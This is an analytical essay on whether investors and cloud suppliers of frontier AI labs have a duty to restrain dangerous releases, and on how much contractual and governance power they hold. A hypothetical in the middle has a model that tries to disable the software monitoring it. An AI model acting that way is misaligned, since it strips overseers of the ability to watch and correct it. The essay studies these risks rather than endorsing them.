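| Causes the harm | A lab releases a model that leaks its users' medical records | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to put it right |
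| Contributes to the harm | A backer insists on a launch date that leaves no time for privacy tests | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible, and help to put it right |
| Is directly linked to the harm | A lab skips the tests on its own initiative, using a backer's cloud service | Use its leverage, with no duty to provide a remedy itself |

Under the commentary, a directly linked company that has leverage to prevent or reduce the harm "should exercise it". If it lacks leverage, "there may be ways for the enterprise to increase it", such as offering the other company training or incentives, or working with others. If it can't increase its leverage either, it "should consider ending the relationship", after looking at whether leaving would itself harm people's rights.

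Leaving is harder when the relationship is "crucial", meaning the company relies on it for something essential that it can't reasonably get elsewhere. A software company that had built all its products on one lab's model might be in this position. The more severe the abuse, the less time the company can wait for improvement before deciding whether to leave. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it must accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

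Wood reads the third level as a leverage-based responsibility, because the company has contributed nothing to the harm but must still act. This looks like a reversal of Ruggie's earlier position, but Mares (2010), in *A Gap in the Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, gives a more charitable explanation. Ruggie told Mares that he had always meant the responsibility to cover abuses within a company's own network of suppliers and subsidiaries, but not abuses unrelated to its business. Mares notes that the examples in Ruggie's 2008 report all involved unrelated abuses, which supports this account. But Mares found no explicit statement of the distinction before 2010, so companies reading the earlier reports could easily have missed it.

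### ISO 26000 moved the other way

While Ruggie was working on the Principles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, was writing ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility. Work began in 2005 and eventually involved 450 representatives of business, labour, governments and other groups from 99 countries. According to Wood, no major international human rights organisation took part directly.

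The near-final 2009 draft of ISO's guide stated that leverage could create responsibility, and that more leverage generally meant more responsibility to use it. Ruggie wrote to the working group in November 2009 to object. Its leaders then rewrote the main passages in consultation with his team, and ISO published the guide in 2010.

Under the final version, being able to use its influence doesn't always give an organisation a responsibility to do so. Whether it has that responsibility is "determined by the extent to which an organization's relationship is contributing to negative impacts". This wording falls somewhere between contribution and connection. For instance, a supplier may do nothing wrong itself, but its relationship with a lab may add to the danger by letting the lab train a larger model.

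The rewriting was incomplete. The clause on labour practices still links a high level of influence to a high level of responsibility to use it, and other clauses encourage organisations to help reduce pollution by others. ISO therefore weakened its leverage rule on Ruggie's advice a year before Ruggie included a leverage rule in his own Principles. The two documents take fairly similar positions, but this is weak evidence that the position is correct, since Ruggie's team helped write both.

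### What current guidance asks of AI investors

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) applied the three-part scheme to AI in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The guidance covers "suppliers of AI inputs", a group that includes venture capital firms and other providers of capital as well as cloud companies and chip makers. A company can belong to more than one group, so Google would have responsibilities both as an investor in Anthropic and as a developer.

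According to the OECD (2026), an investor should first find out which of the companies it funds are developing AI, what they are building and what the risks are. If a developer looks high-risk, the investor should contact it directly and ask which OECD or other standards the developer has committed to, which dangers it has identified, how it ranks them, what it is doing about them and how it checks the results. If the answers are inadequate, the investor can use academic studies or safety ratings while it keeps pressing for more. An outside review such as METR's would serve the same purpose.

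The OECD also distinguishes contributing to a harm from being linked to it. A contribution must be substantial, and can include making it easier for someone else to cause harm or giving them an incentive to. In one example, a company sells worker-monitoring software to an employer with a record of illegal union-busting, and the employer uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the software lacked safeguards and the customer's record made misuse likely. It would not have contributed if it had provided the software to a university for a study of productivity and the university had secretly monitored its own staff.

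In another example, a company developing a test for skin cancer buys labelled images from a firm whose workers suffer psychological harm from viewing graphic pictures. At first the buyer is only linked to that harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may come to contribute to it. None of these examples involves an investor, but the last one applies easily to a fund that joins a lab's next funding round after reading about failed safety tests.

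The guidance on severity suits catastrophic risk quite well. Companies should consider how grave a harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is. A developer facing one unlikely but very severe risk and another that is likely but milder should monitor both and be ready to respond to them. If a developer isn't confident that it can train a safe model at the planned size, it could train a smaller one, and a worried investor could ask it to do so.

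The OECD avoided tying its method to a fixed list of dangers so that the guidance would not go out of date. In OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, campaigners said they were disappointed that the final text failed to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. Their complaint has some merit, because investors who must set their own priorities can focus on the risks that are convenient for them.

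The UN is working on advice specifically for investors. The B-Tech project at its human rights office, which covers technology companies, held a consultation in Tokyo in April 2026 after similar events in New York, São Paulo and Seoul. Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital* reports that participants discussed how an investor's leverage depends on its role and market position, and how smaller organisations struggle to have any effect. They concentrated on companies that collect and sell personal data, and on the resulting threats to privacy, equality and free expression, which differ greatly from the danger of a model escaping human control.

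### A backer that owns shares and supplies the computing power

Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a lab and supplies most of its computing power. The lab's tests suggest that its latest model sometimes tries to switch off the software that monitors it, and the lab plans to train a larger version anyway.

The company easily meets the connection criterion. It is both an owner of the lab and a supplier to it, and its chips would train the dangerous model. Either relationship might be enough alone, and together they strengthen the duty.

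It probably meets the ability criterion too, since it has several options that might help. It can ask to see the full test results, raise them with the lab's directors, offer its own engineers to improve the monitoring, and make further tests a condition of the next supply contract. It can also ask the lab's other suppliers to set the same condition. Agreements between competitors can break competition law, but the OECD notes that credible initiatives on responsible conduct typically don't, and suggests consulting the authorities and being open about the initiative.

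Whether the cost is acceptable depends on the step. Suppose the company makes $100 billion a year in profit. Asking for test results costs almost nothing, and delaying the training by three months might cost $1 billion, which seems modest. Losing the lab as a customer might cost $30 billion. Wood judges cost relative to the severity of the threat as well as the company's resources, so $30 billion would be too much to ask over a minor privacy problem but might be modest with billions of lives at risk.

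The threat is the hardest criterion to judge, because Wood doesn't explain how likely a harm has to be. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is clearly substantial. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight, which is still a reason to take cheap precautions, but not to give up $30 billion. Evidence that the model resists monitoring should make the company take the threat more seriously, even if nobody can turn that evidence into a reliable percentage.

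Suppose the company does all it reasonably can and the lab still goes ahead. On Wood's view, the company may have met its leverage-based duty. Under the Guiding Principles, the company should also consider leaving. If another supplier would take over immediately and set no conditions, leaving could make things worse, and the company might do better to stay and keep pressing. If the lab would need a year to replace it, leaving would delay the training, and a credible threat to leave might make the lab change its plans.

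### Whether connection is contribution under another name

The cloud company in this example is connected to the danger because the lab would use its chips to train the model. Supplying chips for general use resembles selling monitoring software to the university, so the company may have been only linked to the danger before it saw the test results. If it reads them and keeps delivering chips for the larger model, it is more like the firm that sold the software to the union-busting employer.

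In that case it has a stricter duty than the one Wood derives from leverage. Under the Guiding Principles, it must stop contributing and then use its leverage to reduce any remaining danger. Wood also thinks a duty not to contribute can require a company to give up its business, whereas a leverage-based duty cannot. His theory therefore adds little for the most heavily involved backers, because what they supply already gives them a duty that can demand more.

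Connection and contribution often overlap, because business relationships usually consist of paying, lending, supplying or buying, and any of these can contribute to what the other company does. Even the glue manufacturer contributed by making the glue. To find out whether connection matters in its own right, we need cases of connection without contribution.

Wood gives the example of a company that pollutes a town's water. He thinks other companies in the town have a stronger duty to object than companies with no presence there. But local companies probably also know more about the pollution, and their managers may meet the polluter's managers regularly. If a distant company had the same knowledge and influence, it is hard to see why its location should matter. Wood's example of a murdered employee is more convincing. An employer seems to owe something to a person who worked for it for 20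 years, even when it had nothing to do with the killing and has no more influence over the police than neighbouring companies do.

"Connection" covers several things, including contribution, better access and loyalty. A backer can contribute to a lab and have better access to it, but it has no special loyalty to most of the people the lab endangers.

Wood's view makes a difference when an investor has contributed very little because it bought its shares and board seat from an earlier backer, and when there may be no emergency that would create a duty of rescue. The contribution view has trouble explaining why this investor should speak up about poor safety testing, whereas Wood can point to the investor's relationship with the lab and its ability to influence decisions. His answer seems right, although a critic could say that the duty comes from accepting a role in running the company rather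 than from leverage.

Mares raises a related problem with Ruggie's framework. Ruggie based the duties of companies "merely associated" with an abuse on an emerging social norm, voluntary standards and a loose notion of complicity. Mares agrees that these companies should act but considers that basis too weak, and looks for a better one in the law of negligence. His argument concerns companies that lead a business group or supply network, so it would apply more naturally to a parent company that owns a lab than to an outside investor with a few board rights.

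The Guiding Principles also cast doubt on whether leverage is a ground of responsibility. Under them, a company that is directly linked to a harm but has too little leverage should look for ways to get more. If leverage created the responsibility, a company without any would have no reason to seek it. Wood could reply that being able to acquire leverage is a kind of ability. But he also writes that the strength of a company's connections "does most of the moral work" in deciding how far its responsibilities extend. The most natural reading is that connection is the main ground of responsibility, some ability is a necessary condition, and greater leverage increases what the company must do.

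This brings Wood close to Young, but he doesn't share her condition that people must contribute to the harmful process to bear responsibility. He also assigns duties to companies individually instead of treating responsibility as shared, though he concedes that a collective theory may eventually be necessary.

### When the people at risk are everyone

Human rights guidance is usually written with particular victims in mind, such as the workers in a factory or the residents of a polluted town. Under the commentary to Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should try to understand "the specific impacts on specific people" and consult those who may be affected. An investor can't consult eight billion people about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The commentary allows companies to consult independent experts when direct consultation is impossible, but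 experts can only estimate the risk and have no authority to accept it on everyone's behalf.

Still, a threat to everyone also threatens each person's right to life, and it would be strange if a danger stopped being a human rights problem because it had become global. The Principles cover potential harms as well as actual ones. Severity depends on a harm's scale, its scope and whether it can be remedied, and human extinction would be as bad as possible on all three. When companies can't address every harm at once, Principle 24 gives priority to the most severe harms and to those that delay would make irreversible.

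The rules on remedies don't help with extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate, so all of the effort would have to go into prevention. A framework built around the rights of existing people may also leave out part of what is at stake. Extinction would prevent countless future people from existing, and it is doubtful that someone who never exists has a right to be born. Philosophers who care about those people need a further reason, beyond anyone's rights, for preventing extinction, though eight billion deaths would be reason enough for most investors to act.

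Wood's own theory faces a more serious difficulty because he accepts a close relationship with the victims as a sufficient connection. An AI catastrophe would threaten the employees of every company in the world, so even a bakery with 20 long-serving staff would have a morally significant connection to the danger. So would the billionaire with no stake in any lab, if they employed anyone. The bakery would have no duty only because it can't influence the lab, while the billionaire, who could stop a release with a phone call, would have one. Wood's view would therefore give almost the same answer as the view that ability alone creates a duty.

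Wood criticises the "direct link" in the Guiding Principles as too restrictive, but the restriction is useful here. The link covers only harms that a business relationship connects to the company's own operations, products or services, so having employees in danger is not enough. Wood could adopt a similar rule for threats to everyone, counting only a company's relationship with the lab or the danger's relevance to its business. The bakery and the billionaire would then have no leverage-based duty, although the billionaire might still have a duty of rescue in an emergency. The cloud company and the investor with the second-hand board seat would keep their duties.

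## How much power strategic backers have over the labs

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the real companies that most resemble the cloud company with a 10% stake. Each owns part of a frontier lab and also sells it computing power, under contracts worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. But no published document gives them, or the labs' other outside investors, a right to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing a model. Backers can still make it expensive for a lab to ignore them, and a few could probably delay the training of a new model. Many of the contracts are secret, so any estimate of the backers' power is partly guesswork.

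### OpenAI's backers

Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI's business when the lab reorganised in October 2025, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so Microsoft's stake is probably smaller now. The reorganisation turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

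Microsoft once had something close to a veto over OpenAI's reorganisation. OpenAI needed its consent, and the two companies negotiated for months. Microsoft agreed as part of a deal in which OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure cloud services and Microsoft gave up its right to be first in line to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft's power was important, but it applied to a change in corporate structure, and Microsoft used it to get commercial terms.

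OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their ties again in April 2026. Under OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft remains the lab's main cloud partner and keeps a licence to its models until 2032, but OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company and license its technology to others. Willison (2026) concludes from the new wording that a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI) no longer applies. It would have changed Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had built AI that matched people across most valuable work. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* argues that Microsoft now profits from OpenAI mainly as a large shareholder.

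One of the April terms might let Microsoft delay a dangerous release. OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception wouldn't apply if Microsoft could host a new model but refused because it thought the model was unsafe, so Microsoft might be able to delay the launch by starting a contract dispute. OpenAI would reply that it is free to use other clouds, and it would have a good case. Only a summary of the agreement is public, so nobody outside the two companies can say who would win.

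Any delay would also cost Microsoft money. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, in the quarter that ended in September 2026.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns about 13% of OpenAI (EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026)). It invested its latest $30 billion in three equal payments in April, July and October, according to the Chinese financial news site 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). An investor that pays in instalments can threaten to withhold the next one, but SoftBank has now paid everything it promised in that round.

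In 2025, SoftBank had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but said it might cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to reorganise by the end of the year. This is the clearest public example of a backer making its funding depend on a lab's decision. The condition pushed OpenAI towards a structure that suited investors, but OpenAI wanted to reorganise anyway, so SoftBank may have made little difference to the outcome.

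In February 2026, OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. On those figures, Amazon would own about 6% and Nvidia about 3.6%, but Amazon was to pay only $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. Amazon could withhold any part of the $35 billion that it has not yet paid.

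None of these investors has the right to appoint a director. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments* reports that OpenAI promised Delaware that only its nonprofit parent would appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board for several months but gave it up in July 2024.

That leaves computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of contracts signed by OpenAI. Oracle, a software and cloud company, has about $300 billion of this, Microsoft has $250 billion, and Amazon has about $138 billion (its total minus Anthropic's contract). These are rough figures from a site for investors, and they include some contracts at their maximum value. No supplier seems to have half of OpenAI's future computing power, and Oracle, the largest, is not one of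 its main investors. OpenAI could probably survive losing any one of them, although replacing $250 billion worth of data centres would take a long time.

### Anthropic's backers

Amazon and Google own sizeable stakes in Anthropic but have almost no votes. Shortly before the IPO, Anthropic projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% of its stock afterwards and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)). Their agreements limit Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit, which may be how Amazon came to exceed 12%. Neither had a board or observer seat when competition authorities examined their investments in 2024.

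Microsoft and Nvidia are smaller investors. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. At the $350 billion valuation that news outlets reported at the time, these sums would have bought stakes of less than 1.5% and 3%, and later share sales will have reduced both.

Contracts for computing power give the three cloud companies a better claim to influence. The table uses figures from Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) analyse those figures.

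| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Average per year | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic can leave if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $11.0 billion | The same, if Amazon is at fault |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 | $6.7 billion | The same, and Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
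| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | From early 2027, either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

As the last row shows, Anthropic would pay SpaceX more per year at full capacity than the minimum it owes the other three combined. SpaceX owns xAI, the rival lab behind Grok, and as far as the published accounts show, it has no shares in Anthropic. The company with the clearest legal right to take away a large part of Anthropic's computing power is therefore a competitor rather than a backer. If the ability to restrain a lab is enough to create a duty, SpaceX could have a duty to use that right in an emergency. It could also have that duty on Wood's view, because selling to Anthropic connects it to the danger. A test limited to shareholders would not cover SpaceX.

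Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a weaker legal position. If one of them stopped supplying Anthropic over safety, it would probably be breaking its contract unless a clause allowed it. Anthropic could then sue and escape the minimum payments. Amazon would be risking $110 billion of fairly dependable income. Cloud contracts often let the supplier suspend a customer that breaks the law or endangers other customers, but nobody has published these contracts in full. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists exhibits that include financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but not the main cloud contracts.

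A supplier worried about a lab's next model has the quieter option of putting that lab at the back of the queue and delivering late. Data centres often open behind schedule, and Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chip capacity it rents was arriving later than planned. Delivering late on purpose would be dishonest if the supplier blamed building delays, and it would be a poor way to get the lab to improve its safety testing, since the lab wouldn't know what the supplier wanted.

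The backers have also promised Anthropic more money on certain conditions. Google will provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. This commitment shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the IPO, and Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom, a chip company, will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on its equipment.

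These funding conditions reward growth. If Anthropic held back a dangerous model, it could miss its revenue target, and Google would then have the right to defer funding. Google could choose not to, and it could promise in advance not to penalise a pause. But without such a promise, the financing gives Anthropic a small reason not to pause.

Strategic backers have little power over Anthropic because it no longer needs their money very badly. At the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its IPO then raised $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), most of it from new shares. Google and Amazon could withhold at most $35 billion between them. A refusal to pay would now be a nuisance, though it could have changed Anthropic's plans when Amazon first invested in 2023.

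Sales are a better source of leverage. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made about 44% of its revenue through cloud companies' online marketplaces. These marketplaces bill the customers, take a fee, and pass on the rest. A cloud company that disliked a new model could refuse to list it. This wouldn't stop the release, because customers could still buy the model from Anthropic directly, but some large firms prefer to buy through a cloud company they already use.

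Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Because they compete with Anthropic, their advice about slowing down is easy to distrust.

### Who can overrule the investors

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a release. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that it can prevent the release of a new product. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

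Under this rule, OpenAI's directors would have to disregard an argument from SoftBank that a delay would reduce the value of its shares, but they could act on its warning that a model was too dangerous to release. A backer that wants more caution is therefore in a better position at OpenAI than one that wants less, at least on paper.

When OpenAI reorganised, the boards of the nonprofit and the company had the same members, except that the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the nonprofit's board. In *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a critic named Hedley argues that this overlap seriously weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors, because they would be dismissing themselves. The state of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, made the lab promise that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit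 on the company's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). Kolter counts as one of the two, so the promise required only one more.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap mattered less because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to its mission, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's earlier plans, also welcomed the rule about safety decisions. It is right that the rule gives the authorities something to enforce, but an attorney general would first have to find out about a bad decision, and might not do so until after the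 release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they are not supposed to gain from a higher share price. Lichtenberg lists the four who were serving in October, with a fifth seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust
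- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security.

None of the trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The trust can vote only on the directors it elects. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace those directors.

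Anthropic's seven founders hold the remaining control. Their special share carries 50.1% of general votes and elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in proportion to the public shareholders' votes. The share expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Chief executive Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities, under proxies they can't revoke. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

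This arrangement protects the lab equally well from investors who want it to take more risks and those who want it to take fewer.

Investors in xAI have even less say. SpaceX bought the lab in February 2026 and then sold shares to the public in June, but Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. If Musk wants to release a model, no other shareholder can outvote him. Alphabet, by contrast, owns all of Google DeepMind, so its managers can stop a release there on their own authority, a power they lack over Anthropic.

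### What the competition authorities found

Two competition authorities have studied whether these investments gave the cloud companies influence over the labs. Their findings are now rather old but still useful, because the authorities had access to documents the public has never seen.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report in January 2025 on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the staff applied no legal test of control. They found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of the lab's revenue, along with various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to exclude competitors. The labs also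 had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change supplier and could give the cloud company sensitive information about the lab's technology.

A right to be consulted could help a backer worried about safety, because the backer can learn of a lab's plans while the lab can still change them. But the FTC's staff were studying competition, and they did not investigate whether any cloud company could stop a dangerous model.

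The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did have a test to apply. It can review a deal as a merger only if two businesses have stopped being distinct and the deal meets a threshold for size. Businesses can stop being distinct at three levels of control:

| Level | What the investor can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the other company's commercial policy in an important way, through votes, board seats, or other arrangements such as a contract the company depends on |
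| De facto control | Decide that policy in practice, without owning most of the votes |
| Controlling interest | Decide it by owning most of the votes |

In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy when it first invested in 2019, but had not since acquired de facto control. The partnership was therefore outside the merger rules. The CMA found no de facto control partly because OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. The April 2026 agreement reduced that dependence further.

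The CMA found in November 2024 that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Two months earlier it had closed its review of Amazon's investment without deciding whether Amazon had such influence. Anthropic's UK revenue was below the £70 million threshold then in force, and the two companies didn't have a large enough combined share of any UK market, so the outcome didn't depend on Amazon's influence. The Amazon decision is therefore not a finding that Amazon has little power over Anthropic, though some commentators treat it as one.

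All three decisions came before the biggest contracts in this section. Google's contract with Anthropic was worth far less in 2024 than today's minimum of $121.3 billion, and the CMA might reach a different answer if it looked again. The test is about commercial policy, such as what a company sells and at what price. Microsoft could strongly influence where OpenAI sells its models without influencing how OpenAI tests them. A supplier could also influence how a lab tests its models but not where it sells them, if the lab's safety staff value the advice of the supplier's engineers.

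### The November 2023 crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI but had no vote or seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had agreed to leave. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the later reorganisation of OpenAI to these events. Microsoft had a great deal of informal power, but that power depended on the employees, who wanted Altman to return and had shares whose value was at risk. A backer that tried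 to make a lab slow down could face opposition from the staff. Formal power may not be enough either, since the board had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last.

### Power to block, to impose costs and to be heard

A backer has power to block a decision if the lab cannot lawfully go ahead without the backer's consent. It has power to penalize the lab if the lab can go ahead but will lose money, customers or computing power as a result. It has power to be heard if the people in charge will listen to it but can still do as they like.

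On the published evidence, no outside investor in OpenAI or Anthropic can block a model release. OpenAI's safety committee and each lab's managers can. Microsoft's known blocking power covered OpenAI's corporate structure, not its models, though private agreements may contain other, unreported vetoes.

Most of the backers can impose costs, and the means vary a good deal.

| Backer and lab | Main way to impose costs | What weakens it |
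|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | Refuse or delay Azure capacity | OpenAI can use other clouds, and Microsoft would put about 11% of its revenue at risk |
| Amazon, OpenAI | Delay capacity, or withhold any investment it still owes | Oracle and Microsoft both have larger contracts |
| SoftBank, OpenAI | Stay out of the next funding round | It has already paid what it promised |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | Send scarce chips to other customers first | OpenAI gets its chips through several cloud companies |
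| Google, Anthropic | Defer funding, delay capacity, or refuse to list a model | Anthropic has plenty of cash and other suppliers |
| Amazon, Anthropic | Delay capacity, or refuse to list a model | The same, and a breach could cost Amazon a $110 billion contract |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Deliver late, or refuse to list a model | It has the smallest of the three cloud contracts |
| Nvidia, Anthropic | Send scarce chips to other customers first | Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon |

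A supplier that cuts off a lab's data centres is more likely to delay a model that is still being trained. Training a large model takes a huge number of chips working together for weeks or months, and a lab that lost a major data centre halfway through might have to start again somewhere else. Google or Amazon could probably delay one of Anthropic's training runs this way, and Microsoft could probably do the same to OpenAI, if the run was using their data centres and they were willing to break a contract. Once a model is trained, the lab can run it on whatever chips it has left. It might serve fewer customers or charge them more, but it could still release the model, so a supplier that waits until the week before a launch has lost most of its power to stop it.

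SoftBank could only press for safeguards, and in most circumstances the same is true of Nvidia, even though both labs depend on its chips. Nvidia sells largely to cloud companies and server makers, so to cut off one lab it would have to stop them from passing capacity on to that lab. That would annoy some of its biggest customers and might well draw scrutiny from competition authorities. Microsoft has little more power over Anthropic, which could replace a contract the size of Microsoft's sooner than it could replace Google's.

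Being heard is a weaker power than the other two, but backers are most likely to use it. Amazon's chief executive can call Anthropic's and will get an answer. A large supplier's engineers also work closely with a lab's, so they may notice problems that are never reported to the board. If a lab's managers are already unsure about a release, a serious objection from Google or Microsoft could tip the decision. A backer that had given sensible technical advice for years would have a better chance of doing this than one that had only asked about revenue.

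### Commercial power and safety power

Nearly all of the backers' known rights are commercial. They cover where a lab sells its products, how much it spends, which cloud it uses first and when it gets its next payment. None of the published agreements described here gives an investor a right over safety, such as the right to see the results of dangerous-capability tests, insist on an outside evaluation before a release, or pause payments if a lab breaks its own safety policy.

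A backer can sometimes use its commercial power to influence safety, as when a supplier offers better terms to a lab that improves its monitoring. But commercial power doesn't always bring power over safety. Oracle has OpenAI's largest contract, and nothing suggests that it gets more information about OpenAI's safety tests than the public does. A company without that information can easily use its leverage at the wrong time or over the wrong model.

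Secrecy makes the backers' power hard to judge from outside. OpenAI doesn't yet publish the accounts and contracts that a listed company must, and AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for most of its computing deals. Anthropic has published more, but Rijo notes that it blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's. The law allows a company to leave out details that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and identified 18 separate relationships, but the two sides named each other in only four. Anthropic's prospectus never mentions Akamai, a cloud company to which it has committed about $11.6 billion.

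This secrecy doesn't excuse the backers, because they know the terms of their own contracts. Amazon knows whether it could lawfully suspend service to Anthropic over a safety problem, and Microsoft knows whether it could keep a model off Azure. Either company could publish the answer. They could also ask for better rights when they next negotiate. Amazon already releases its money in $5 billion installments as Anthropic adds computing capacity, and it could propose that one installment in the next agreement depend on an independent safety evaluation.

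## Whether using that power would reduce the risk

If Amazon made a payment to Anthropic depend on an independent safety evaluation, that would reduce the risk only if Anthropic agreed and could not get the money elsewhere on easier terms. Even then, rival labs could cancel out the benefit, and the evaluation might miss the danger.

An investor's ability to make the lab hold back depends partly on whether the lab would comply and whether it could replace the investor. If the lab does hold back, how much this reduces the risk depends partly on what rivals do and which restraint the lab adopts.

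reduction in risk = capacity × (risk without restraint − risk with restraint)

In the earlier example, restraint cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and a backer with a capacity of 0.15 lowered it by 0.15 percentage points. Now suppose a rival takes over most of the restrained lab's work and the risk falls only to 1.8%. The same backer lowers it by 0.03 percentage points, which still saves 2.4 million lives on average. If the rival is so careless that the risk rises to 2.2%, the backer raises it by 0.03 points.

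### Whether the lab would comply

Most of the evidence on investors' influence comes from publicly traded companies. In *Active Ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) studied a large institutional investor that pressed 613 American companies to improve their environmental, social or governance practices between 1999 and 2009. The investor made 2,152 attempts, most involving several rounds of contact, and the companies did what the investor asked in 18% of them. Governance requests succeeded 24% of the time, and environmental and social requests 13%. Successful attempts took nearly a year and a half on average.

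That doesn't mean the investor's capacity is 0.18, because some companies would have made the change anyway, and capacity excludes those. The investor also tended to approach large, mature companies that were performing poorly, so the rate might be different for other companies. Chambers, Dimson and Quigley (2019), in *To Divest or to Engage?*, acknowledge that it is hard to credit a success to any particular investor.

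Other studies found higher rates. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 64 works on investors' influence. Five of them measured how often companies did what shareholders asked, and found success rates from 18% to 60%. In two of the five, the companies' sustainability ratings rose afterwards, so the evidence doesn't rest only on investors' own judgments of their success. Requests were more likely to succeed if they would cost the company little and if the investor owned more of it. A more recent review, *The impact of sustainable investing* (2023), argues that influence builds gradually as different kinds of shareholder coordinate their efforts.

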